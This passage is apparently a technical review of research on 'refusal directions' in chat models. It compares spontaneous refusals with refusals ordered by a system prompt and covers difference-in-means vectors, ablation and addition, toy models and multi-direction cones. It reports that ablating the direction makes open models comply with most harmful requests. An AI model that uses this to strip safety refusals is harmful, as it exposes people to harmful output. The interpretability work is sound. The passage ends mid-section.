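# Refusal directions in chat models: harmful requests compared with orders to refuse

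## Two kinds of refusal and how a direction is computed from each

A chat model is a language model trained to reply to requests in conversation. Developers train most chat models to refuse requests for harmful material, and whoever writes a model's instructions can also order it to refuse requests that it would otherwise answer. A model computes many numbers as it reads a request, and researchers have found directions among those numbers that separate refused requests from answered ones. Most of this work starts from harmful requests, and it leaves open whether refusal under orders depends on the same direction.

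*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each kind of refusal from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model with public weights. In the first, a user asks for text that viciously bullies a child. The model declines, though nothing in the prompt orders it to, and suggests that anyone who needs help talk to a parent, teacher or counsellor. In the second, the prompt orders the model to refuse every request, and the model declines to explain how nuclear fission differs from nuclear fusion, which is ordinary school physics.

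The bullying case is a spontaneous refusal, which the model's safety training produces in response to a harmful request, with no order to refuse in the prompt. The fission case is an instructed refusal, in which the model declines a benign request because an instruction orders it to. Such an order usually sits in the system prompt, the text a developer places in the model's input to set rules for the conversation. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) used a system prompt of this kind to make models refuse even to name the three primary colours. Both kinds differ from over-refusal, in which the model turns down a harmless request without being ordered to, often because the request sounds dangerous (for example, how to kill the lights in a room).

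### Activations, layers and the chat template

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a second component transforms each vector separately, and the layer adds both results to the vector it received. Later layers can therefore still use earlier results (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024, *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*). The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B, which several refusal experiments use, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to predict the next token, appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

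A chat template wraps the user's request in fixed formatting tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. Two positions in the resulting prompt matter for refusal. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's request. The last template token is the final formatting token before the reply, and the model uses the vector at this position to predict the reply's first token. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at both positions can draw on the whole request.

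Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, read activations from the template tokens that follow the request, because the model is already preparing its response at that point. Siu and colleagues add that these tokens are the same for every request, so their activations contain less information about the request's topic. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compute a refusal direction at the last template token and a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token. The harmfulness direction tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, whether or not it refuses.

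### From two sets of prompts to one direction

The standard recipe is the difference in means. A researcher collects two sets of inputs, runs the model on both, averages the activations over each set at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

d = (mean activation over set A) − (mean activation over set B)

Arditi and colleagues put 128 harmful instructions in set A and 128 harmless ones in set B. Averaging is useful because it removes whatever varies from prompt to prompt within a set. But d, the difference between the two averages, includes every average difference between the sets, not only the one the researcher cares about. The harmful instructions came from collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers built to test safety training, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The two sets therefore presumably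 differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm, and d includes those differences too.

A model with L layers and several template tokens yields one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token. Arditi and colleagues choose among them using another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They look for the vector that best suppresses refusal when they remove it and best induces refusal when they add it, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. This selection uses spontaneous refusals but no instructed ones, so if the chosen direction works less well on instructed refusals, some of the gap may come from the selection.

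To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, which ignores how long the vectors are and measures only how closely they align:

cos(d₁, d₂) = (d₁ · d₂) / (|d₁| |d₂|)

The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In 4,096 dimensions, unlike in two or three, two directions picked at random are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.016 above or below zero. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore well beyond chance, but the two vectors still have little in common.

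Lee and colleagues compute their refusal direction using principal component analysis instead of taking a difference in means. This method finds the line along which the activations vary most. When the activations form two well-separated groups, that line runs roughly from one group to the other, so the result resembles a difference in means.

### Adding a direction and taking it away

A direction computed this way is only a correlation. Activations differ between the two sets of inputs, but the model might not use that difference. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations and observing the replies.

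Activation addition pushes the activation x along the direction d:

x′ = x + a·d

The number a sets the strength of the push. Lee and colleagues warn that a large value can make the text incoherent and a small one may have no effect. Arditi and colleagues add the whole difference in means, which moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one.

Directional ablation removes the part of x that lies along d. Let u be d scaled to length one. The number u·x measures how far x extends along that direction, and the operation subtracts exactly that much:

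x′ = x − (u·x)u

Afterwards u·x′ equals zero, and everything perpendicular to u stays as it was.

Adding a direction on requests that the model normally answers tests whether it is sufficient to make the model refuse. Ablating it on requests that the model normally refuses tests whether it is necessary for refusal. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. If a model can arrive at a refusal by two separate routes and d belongs to only one of them, adding d will produce refusals, but ablating it will not affect refusals that take the other route. Arditi and colleagues report that the direction from harmful and harmless requests passes both tests in 13 open chat models, and call it necessary and sufficient for refusal, though they tested only spontaneous refusals.

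Both words are stronger than the experiments justify. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains why. Ablation shows that a behaviour depended on a feature under the test conditions, but a different feature might compensate on other inputs. Addition shows that a direction can produce the behaviour in some context, but it may do so by skipping the computation that would normally come first. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad et al., 2026) therefore treats both interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not as proof that it is the cause.

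Redundancy can make an ablation fail, because several features can carry the same behaviour and removing one leaves the others in place. *Many Are My Names* (2026) studies the personas of chat models, using sparse autoencoders to break activations down into many small features. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be associated with. An ablation that leaves a behaviour unchanged is therefore weaker evidence than one that changes it.

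Arditi and colleagues add the direction at one layer but ablate it at every layer and token position, since later layers could otherwise add it back. Ablation sets the component along the direction to zero, but Siu and colleagues point out that harmless requests may have some baseline amount of it. Affine concept editing instead removes the component and then restores the average amount found on harmless requests.

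Finally, researchers need a way to decide which replies count as refusals. Arditi and colleagues search the replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Siu and colleagues object that phrase-matching both flags replies that aren't refusals and misses some that are. For example, a search for replies that open with "I" will flag "I can do that!" and miss "Here's why I cannot help". Phrase-matching is even less reliable for instructed refusals, because the order may dictate the refusal's wording. Wang and colleagues have a second language model decide whether a reply is a refusal and check that it is coherent. This check matters because a model that produces nonsense after an ablation has stopped refusing without answering the request.

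### Four contrasts

Everything now turns on which inputs go into the two sets. Four designs matter for comparing spontaneous with instructed refusal.

The most common design, used by Arditi and colleagues, compares harmful requests with harmless ones. It suits spontaneous refusal because neither set contains an order to refuse. But the sets differ both in whether the requests are harmful and in whether the model refuses them. If the model refuses nearly every harmful request and answers nearly every harmless one, the difference in means cannot separate harmfulness from refusal.

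The natural counterpart for instructed refusal is one benign request with and without an order to refuse. Neither version is harmful, but here too something besides the refusal varies, because the order adds text and a commanding tone. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) shows how much an instruction alone can shape an activation. It applies the same design to instructions about format and language, comparing activations at the last token of the input in Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft. Two unrelated questions that both carried an instruction to answer in Urdu had more similar activations than a single question with and without that instruction. An instruction to put the answer in quotation marks affected the activations less. The model does use something that the contrast captures, since adding the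 resulting directions to prompts with no written instruction raised compliance from around 10% to about 30%. With the written instruction and no added direction, compliance was between 60% and 90%.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) use a related design in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They take about 50 pairs of prompts for each of 67 behaviours, including one they call refusal strictness. Each pair has two versions of one prompt, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it.

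In the third design, the researcher writes the refusal into the input. Lee and colleagues take a benign instruction such as "Explain dark matter" and follow it with either "Sorry I can't" or "Sure! Let me". They combine 100 instructions with 100 typical openings of each kind to make 10,000 pairs. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use a similar design for one of the comparison methods in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, taking the mean difference over 100 benign requests with refusing and complying templates. Wang and colleagues use whole replies instead of openings. They instruct the model to write refusing and affirming answers to the same harmless queries, keep 200 pairs that pass a check, and read the activation at the end of each reply.

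This contrast has the advantage of keeping the request identical, but the activations come from a point where the text already contains a refusal. The resulting direction may reflect the decision to refuse, or only the apologetic tone of the preceding text. The contrast also fits neither kind of refusal well, because the request is harmless, as in an instructed refusal, but the text need not contain an order to refuse.

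The remaining design compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses it to avoid the flaw in the common design. Zhao and colleagues sort requests into four groups, by whether they are harmful or harmless and whether the model refuses or answers them. The common design in effect compares refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, so the two sides differ in both harmfulness and refusal. *ALTSTEER* has harmful requests on both sides, so features of harmful content should largely cancel and features of refusal should remain.

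Harm probably doesn't cancel out completely, because the harmful requests the model answers may well be milder or vaguer than the ones it refuses. The method also requires a model that answers enough harmful requests to fill the second set, and well-trained models answer few.

| Contrast | Harm in the request | Refusal | Order to refuse | Wording of the reply in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests against harmless requests | Varies | Varies | Absent from both sets | No reply yet |
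| One benign request, with and without an order to refuse | Absent from both sets | Varies | Varies | No reply yet |
| One benign request, followed by a refusing or a complying reply | Absent from both sets | Varies, but as text that the researcher supplies | Usually absent from both sets | Varies |
| Harmful requests refused against harmful requests answered | Present in both sets, perhaps in different degrees | Varies | Absent from both sets | No reply yet |

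Refusal varies in every row, but each row has a different set of other things that vary with it. Papers use the terms "refusal direction" and "refusal vector" regardless of which contrast produced the vector. When two such vectors differ, the difference may be due to refusal or to something in one of the other columns.

### A toy example with a single refusal mechanism

A simple calculation shows how easily the other columns can mislead. Suppose a model's activations have only three axes, given by the perpendicular unit vectors h (harm), r (refusal) and o (the presence of an order). A neutral request is at zero on all three. The model refuses whenever the r component of its activation exceeds 1, whatever the cause. By construction, both kinds of refusal use the same mechanism.

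Let a harmful request produce the state 3h + 4r, and let a benign request with an order to refuse produce 4r + 3o. Subtracting the neutral state changes neither, so these are also the directions for spontaneous and instructed refusal, respectively. Each vector has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25. Only the r parts overlap, so the directions are similar but not the same, with a cosine of (4 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.64.

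Adding either direction to a neutral request supplies the same 4 units of r, and the model refuses. The addition test therefore can't distinguish the two directions, although one also adds 3 units of harm and the other 3 units of "there is an order here".

Ablation gives another picture. Scaled to length one, the spontaneous direction is 0.6h + 0.8r. A harmful request lies entirely along it, so ablation removes the whole signal and the model answers. The instructed state 4r + 3o extends only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 units along the same direction. Ablation therefore subtracts 3.2 × (0.6h + 0.8r), which is 1.92h + 2.56r, and leaves −1.92h + 1.44r + 3o. Of the original 4 units of r, 1.44 are still there. That is above the threshold, so the model goes on refusing. The calculation runs the same way with the roles reversed:

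| State | Before ablation | After ablating the spontaneous direction | After ablating the instructed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no order | 3h + 4r: refuses | 0: answers | 3h + 1.44r − 1.92o: refuses |
| Benign request with an order to refuse | 4r + 3o: refuses | −1.92h + 1.44r + 3o: refuses | 0: answers |

In the model's replies, each ablation abolishes its own kind of refusal and spares the other. This difference does not by itself prove that there are two refusal mechanisms, and here it would be wrong to infer them. The ablations have different effects because each direction partly represents something other than refusal, so each misses some of the refusal in the other state.

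The result also depends on the threshold. If it were 2 instead of 1, the remaining 1.44 units would fall below it, and ablating either direction would end both kinds of refusal. The experimenter would then draw the opposite conclusion from the same geometry.

In this toy example, a better contrast would show whether the two kinds of refusal share an axis. A harmful request that the model answers would sit at 3h. Subtracting it from 3h + 4r, as the design of Kwon and colleagues does, leaves 4r, which is pure refusal. Ablating that direction removes all 4 units from both states. If the model instead had separate refusal axes for harm and for orders, ablating the first would leave the second at its full 4 units. It therefore helps to measure how much an ablation weakens a refusal as well as whether the model still refuses, because with a threshold of 1, leftovers of 1.44 and 4 units produce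 the same reply.

This illustration does not model real activations. Nobody has shown that harm, refusal and orders lie along three perpendicular axes in a real network, and real refusal does not depend on a single number crossing a threshold. The layers between the intervention and the reply also transform their input in ways much more complex than addition.

Evidence from real models supports the warning about reading too much into a cosine, because directions that look quite different can evidently act through largely the same connections inside a model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) built refusal vectors for the same layer in three ways, one by difference in means over harmful and harmless requests and two by training. The training used refusals of harmless questions, which they obtained by ordering a model to refuse. The vectors had cosines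 of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another. Cheng and colleagues then traced which of the model's internal connections pass on each vector's effect. In the two models where they made the comparison, the sets of connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and the set found for one vector recovered most of the effect of the others. A random set twice as large recovered less than 10%.

A high cosine is not a reliable guide to influence either. Ong and colleagues added directions for dozens of other behaviours in three models and measured the effect on refusal. The effects were almost uncorrelated with each direction's cosine to the refusal direction (−0.09, −0.10 and −0.02). Influence between behaviours was also often asymmetric. In one model, adding a direction for thoroughness made the replies more open about uncertainty, while adding a direction for openness about uncertainty made them less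 thorough. Among the pairs of behaviours with a clear effect both ways, between 18% and 26% had opposite signs like this. Because the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, it could not have predicted both effects in any of those pairs.

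## The direction from harmful and harmless requests

Most later work on refusal either uses the method of Arditi and colleagues or disputes it. They tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), the largest with 72 billion parameters. They found a single direction in each model that controls whether it refuses harmful requests.

### How the direction is chosen

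Each layer and each template token gives one candidate direction, and the choice among the candidates matters a good deal. Cheng and colleagues follow the original procedure with slight changes and set out the scoring in full. The score looks only at the first token of the reply. Models open their refusals in a few characteristic ways, so the researchers list the tokens that usually start one, such as "I", and add up their probabilities to get P. The refusal score is

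log(P / (1 − P))

The refusal score is positive when the model is more likely than not to open with a refusal. Each candidate direction is scored on harmful requests with the direction suppressed, where a good candidate scores low, and on harmless requests with the direction added, where a good candidate scores high.

Candidates must meet three requirements to enter the comparison. Adding the direction must make the model more likely than not to begin with a refusal on harmless requests. Ablating it must barely change the model's predictions on those requests, with a limit of 0.1 on the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The direction must also come from a layer in the first 80% of the model, presumably because a direction close to the output could work just by blocking particular words.

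The selection conditions can exclude nearly every candidate direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found exactly one candidate in Qwen 2.5 7B that induced refusal and had small enough side effects. In many of their models, most candidates had side effects that were too large. A difference in means between harmful and harmless requests therefore doesn't automatically control refusal without large side effects, and finding one that does depends heavily on the selection.

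The token position that gives the best direction also varies by model. Cheng and colleagues found the best direction at the last template token in Gemma 2 2B, the fourth from the end in Llama 3.2 3B and the eighth from the end in Qwen 3 8B.

A system prompt might order the model to reply "Request denied", which starts with none of the listed tokens. Because the procedure scores refusals by their first token, it doesn't favor directions that control refusals worded that way.

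### What ablation and addition do

Arditi and colleagues ran their ablation test on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection, and scored each reply on whether it refused and whether its content was safe. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and produced unsafe replies across the 13 models.

Wollschläger and colleagues repeated the measurement on seven models, six of them newer than any in the original set, using harmful training requests from a different collection. A judge model scored how far each reply complied with the harmful request. They also ran TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions, to check for other effects of the ablation.

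| Model | Compliance, no intervention | Compliance, direction ablated | TruthfulQA, no intervention | TruthfulQA, direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5 | 78.6 | 55.8 | 47.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 79.1 | 61.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9 | 79.7 | 52.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.4 | 53.1 | 46.5 | 42.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.4 | 68.5 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1 | 69.2 | 63.1 | 58.7 |
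| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.9 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 63.3 |

The effect is large in every model, though weakest in the smallest Qwen. The judge also marks down vague or unconvincing replies, so a score of 53 doesn't mean the model refused the other 47%.

The addition test has two versions. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an online preview from April 2024, sets the component along the direction to its average value on harmful requests. The later paper adds the whole difference in means. The two operations have the same effect on an average harmless request. They differ on any other request, because setting the component erases the request's variation along the direction, while adding the difference keeps it.

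The finding about spontaneous refusal has held up well in models that the original paper did not test. Cheng and colleagues added the direction on harmless requests in three models. Without intervention, Gemma 2 2B answered 99% of the requests, Llama 3.2 3B answered all of them, and Qwen 3 8B answered 99.5%. With the direction added, the rates fell to 0%, 3% and 1.5%. Subtracting the same vector on harmful requests raised the share of unsafe replies from 0–4% to 80–85%.

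### What the direction might represent

None of this shows what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a name for what the vector does, and allow that it could represent harm or danger, or something with no plain interpretation. Wollschläger and colleagues use names just as loosely, calling the same difference in means a "harmfulness direction" on one page and a refusal direction on others.

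The contrast can't separate harm from refusal, because the harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses. Selecting among candidate directions by their effects doesn't separate them either. In the toy model of the previous section, a harmful request produces 3h + 4r (3 units of harm, 4 of refusal). If one candidate is pure refusal, 4r, and another is the mixture, 3h + 4r, ablating either one removes all the refusal from a harmful request and leaves a neutral request unchanged. Adding either one to a neutral request supplies 4 units of refusal. The two candidates therefore tie on every criterion. Selection by effect guarantees that the chosen direction controls refusal of harmful requests, but not that it represents refusal alone.

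There is some evidence that the direction carries something besides refusal. In the table above, ablating it lowers every model's TruthfulQA score by between 3.0 and 8.3 points, while scores for general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics change by at most 2.6 points. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for a vector that controls refusal with fewer side effects. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until ablating it ended refusals of harmful requests, adding it caused refusals of harmless ones, and ablating it left replies to harmless requests unchanged. The resulting vectors affected refusal about as strongly as the difference in means (79.9 against 78.6 in Gemma 2 2B, 75.7 against 76.2 in Qwen 2.5 14B) but reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by 40% on average, so part of what the original direction carries is evidently not needed for refusal.

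It is unclear what that part is. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, where the cautious answer tends to be the correct one, so the lost points may reflect lost caution rather than the loss of an unrelated ability. A later section covers separate measurements of harm recognition and refusal, which address the question more directly.

The original test covered only spontaneous refusals, so it also doesn't show whether the same direction is necessary for a model to refuse a physics question when ordered to.

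### More than one direction

The original paper's measurements have held up better than its title's claim that a single direction mediates refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues extended their search from one vector to several perpendicular vectors at once, requiring that every mixture of them with non-negative weights also control refusal. Such a set of mixtures is called a cone. They drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. All the models they tested had refusal cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone got much weaker as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did.

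It's tempting to read a five-dimensional cone as five refusal mechanisms. Perpendicular directions don't warrant that, for two reasons.

The simpler reason is that perpendicular directions can overlap with the same third direction. Take the toy model again, with a refusal axis r and an unrelated axis e, let a harmful request produce 4r, and put the threshold for refusal at 2.5 units of r. Now define

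b₁ = (r + e)/√2 and b₂ = (r − e)/√2

These two directions are perpendicular. Ablating either one leaves 2 units of r, so the model answers. Adding 4 units of either one to a neutral request supplies about 2.8 units of r, so the model refuses. Every direction between them also passes both tests. The toy model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone even though it has only one refusal mechanism.

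The same construction doesn't work in five dimensions, at least in the toy model. A direction passes both tests at that strength only if its cosine with r is more than about 0.62, and at most two mutually perpendicular directions can meet that condition. The larger cones therefore suggest something more complex than a single axis, although ablation in a real model acts at every layer and may remove more than this calculation assumes.

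The other reason is that ablating a direction leaves everything perpendicular to it untouched only at the point of ablation. The next layer computes its output from the altered activation, so it may write less of the perpendicular direction. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B by training a refusal direction that was exactly perpendicular to the difference in means. They measured how strongly each direction appeared in each layer's activations on 128 harmful requests, and found that ablating either direction weakened the other in the later layers.

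They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions v and w meet it if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, w) = cos(x with v ablated, w) and cos(x, v) = cos(x with w ablated, v)

Two directions are independent if removing one doesn't change how strongly the other shows up anywhere downstream. The researchers trained new directions one after another, using a penalty to make each independent of the difference in means and of all the directions found before it. Several of these still controlled refusal, though each new one tended to do so less well than the last.

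The best evidence that these independent directions contribute separately to refusal comes from ablating them together. In Gemma 2 2B, compliance with harmful requests rose with each direction added to the set, and ablating four or more raised it further than ablating the difference in means did. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain, as would be expected if they mostly duplicate one another.

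I would put less weight on the stronger claim in the abstract, that this confirms "multiple distinct mechanisms".

Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction toward the same target replies, which they generated by ablating or adding the difference in means. They acknowledge that shared targets may keep the method from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Their standard also compares how strongly directions appear in the activations on harmful requests, not how the model uses them. Since all the refusals are spontaneous, the result doesn't show that any of the extra directions is used for refusal under orders. It does make separate directions for the two kinds of refusal easier to imagine. If spontaneous refusal already involves several directions, it would be no great surprise if an instructed refusal survived the ablation of one of them.

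### What the added vector acts through

Refusal vectors that point in different directions may still act through the same connections inside a model. As the previous section reported, Cheng and colleagues found that three refusal vectors with low cosines used mostly the same connections. They ran a model with and without the added vector, then let only a chosen subset of connections carry the change and held all the others at their normal values. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect, for instance 900 of 8,790 in Gemma 2 2B and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B. The remaining connections recovered almost none of the effect.

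They also tested which parts of the model matter to the vector's effect. In attention, scores determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and values are the information it receives. Freezing all the scores at their normal level reduced the vector's effect by only 8.83% on average. Freezing the values reduced it by 64%, and removing the vector's direct influence on the component that transforms each token separately reduced it by 45%. Adding a refusal vector thus changes the information that flows through the model much more than it changes the attention scores.

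This limits what addition can show about natural refusals. A model that refuses because of its system prompt must at some point use information from the order, but a vector added halfway through the network produces the refusal without that step. Cheng and colleagues trace connections only from the layer of the addition onward. If spontaneous and instructed refusals worked quite differently in the early layers but identically after that, this experiment would not show the difference.

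Their results also help explain how vectors with a cosine as low as 0.10 can be interchangeable. The vectors kept most of their effect when about 85% of their numbers were set to zero in Gemma 2 2B, and about 96% in Llama 3.2 3B. The remaining numbers overlapped across vectors more often than would be expected by chance. The cosine is calculated from all the numbers, including the many that have little effect.

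The three vectors were not fully independent. To train two of them, the researchers obtained refusals of harmless questions with the order "Treat the following question as dangerous and refuse," which also tells the model to regard the question as harmful. They obtained compliant replies to harmful questions by steering with the first vector, the difference in means. The trained vectors therefore depended partly on the first, and the overlap is weaker evidence than it first appears that both kinds of refusal share a common route.

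The words associated with the vectors are also mixed. Cheng and colleagues translated the vector's effect on individual attention components into vocabulary and found terms for both prohibition and harm. They showed only a selection of the top 20 words for each component, so they could have chosen words that favored their interpretation, but the mixture is consistent with a direction that combines harm with refusal.

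### Models that reason before they reply

All the models so far were run without a written chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes to work through a request before it replies. In a reasoning model, the decision to refuse may come after the last template token. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) tested this in four open models by sampling several chains of thought for each request and several replies for each chain. Compliance varied considerably with the chain, so the request alone did not settle the outcome. In a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the average standard deviation of the compliance score (which runs from 0 to 1) fell from 0.212 to 0.108 once the chain was fixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003.

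They then computed refusal directions from a better contrast than the original. Among 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, they compared those that a model consistently refused with those that it consistently answered, so both groups involve at least some harm. One version averages over the template tokens before the chain of thought, and the other averages over the chain itself. The table shows the share of 487 held-out requests that each model refused.

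| Model | No intervention | Template-token direction ablated | Chain-of-thought direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Those are large drops, but results were mixed on the harder cases. On 24 requests that all four models refused, ablation raised the average compliance score to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and the version of the direction. Some of the shortfall came from unfinished outputs rather than refusals. After ablation of the template-token direction, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish about 40% of its outputs, some of which were stuck in loops or gibberish. The researchers scored the unfinished outputs as zero, while the finished ones scored high.

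Ablation also reduced general ability. Scores on demanding tests of mathematics, science and reasoning typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original level. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is less separable from general ability in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. They may be right, but differences in the tests and the procedure could also contribute to the gap. These tests require long chains of thought, where small disturbances can accumulate. The researchers also chose the layer by its effect on refusal and the coherence of the output, without the KL limit that the original procedure uses to screen out side effects.

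They found that the template-token direction and the chain-of-thought direction generally had low cosine similarity, even within the same model and for the same kind of refusal. A low cosine similarity between a spontaneous and an instructed direction could therefore result solely from measuring the two at different points in the text.

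## Harm recognition and the decision to refuse, measured separately

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests mixes harm with refusal. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the two by using harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They used Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B.

Zhao and colleagues first tested how the template tokens that follow a request affect refusal. They gave each model harmful requests from AdvBench, once in its full chat template and once without those tokens, which made the model start replying right after the last instruction token. Without the tokens, refusals fell from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model may not fully form its refusal until it has processed the template tokens.

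That may be right, but cutting the tokens also removes the mark that ends the user's turn. The model may then continue writing the user's text, or the prompt may no longer resemble its safety training closely enough to trigger a refusal. All three models still refused most of the requests without the template tokens, so the tokens strengthen refusal but aren't necessary for it.

### Sorting requests by harm and by refusal

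The next experiment asked which requests have similar activations. At each layer, and at each of the two token positions, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of refused harmful requests to get one centre, and those of answered harmless requests to get another. They then scored the activation x of any other request by

s(x) = cos(x, refused-harmful centre) − cos(x, answered-harmless centre)

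A positive score puts the request nearer the refused harmful ones. The mismatched requests show whether the score follows harm or refusal.

At the last instruction token, the scores reflected whether a request was harmful. In all three models, most harmful requests that the model answered fell on the harmful side, and most harmless requests that it refused fell on the harmless side. At the last template token, the scores for both groups instead reflected whether the model refused. This change appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring tokens, but only the last instruction token sorted both groups by harm in every model.

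Some of the apparent sorting by harm could be sorting by source, because requests from the same collection tend to be phrased alike. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a collection of safe requests with alarming words in them, such as a question about how to "strangle" options (a financial trade). The pool of answered harmless requests also included XSTest items. Likewise, the answered harmful requests came partly from the same collections as the refused harmful ones. The problem should be smaller at the last template token, which is the same for every request.

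Averaging the score over all layers gives each request a harmfulness reading at the last instruction token and a refusal reading at the last template token. In Llama 2, harmless requests that the model refused had clearly negative harmfulness readings. Zhao and colleagues then used the sign of the harmfulness reading to detect harmful requests, which shows how often the separation holds for individual requests.

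| Model | Refused harmless requests that the reading marks as harmless | Answered harmful requests that the reading marks as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

The left column is good evidence that a model can refuse a request without representing it as harmful. The results in the right column are much weaker outside Llama 2. In the two newer models, over 40% of the harmful requests they answered had a reading on the harmless side, so in those cases the model may have answered because it did not recognize the harm.

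The reading also generalises poorly. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught only about 20% to 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from the category being tested raised this to between 83% and 95%. A request with a low reading may therefore be harmless, or it may just not resemble the harmful requests used to compute the centre.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples of harmful requests being answered. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness readings of those requests barely changed. Some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training, similarly lower the refusal reading while leaving the harmfulness reading high.

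Another result from the fine-tuned models fits this account less well. At the last template token, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful requests that the fine-tuned model answered. The model had refused neither set, but adding the difference to its activations for other harmless requests still made it refuse them. Activations at this token evidently encode more than what the model is about to do.

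### Adding the two directions

Zhao and colleagues derive the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction from almost the same comparison, between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The main difference is the token position at which they read the activations.

Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 produced refusals 94% of the time, compared with 100% for the refusal direction at layer 11. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective at causing refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues speculate that a model uses its harm signal in deciding whether to refuse, but that the signal alone is sometimes not enough to cause a refusal.

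The two directions had an average cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, the activations of held-out refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of answered requests had an average of −0.14, so the two directions differ a good deal. The cosine doesn't show why they differ. One possibility is simply that a model represents the same information differently at the last word of a request and at a formatting token.

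Zhao and colleagues also computed both directions separately for different categories of risk. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. The refusal directions may be more similar because many kinds of harm lead to a single decision to refuse, which an order to refuse could plausibly also trigger, or because activations at template tokens contain less information about the topic.

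### The reply inversion task

Adding either direction causes refusals, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model about the request instead of asking it to carry the request out. In this task, recognizing more harm should make the output less like a refusal.

For example, a request for how to kill the lights in a room is harmless. The prompt describes a user who wants this and instructs the model to answer "Certainly" if it could cause harm and "No" otherwise, so the correct answer is "No". A direction that makes the request seem harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", while one that only makes the model more likely to refuse should leave it at "No".

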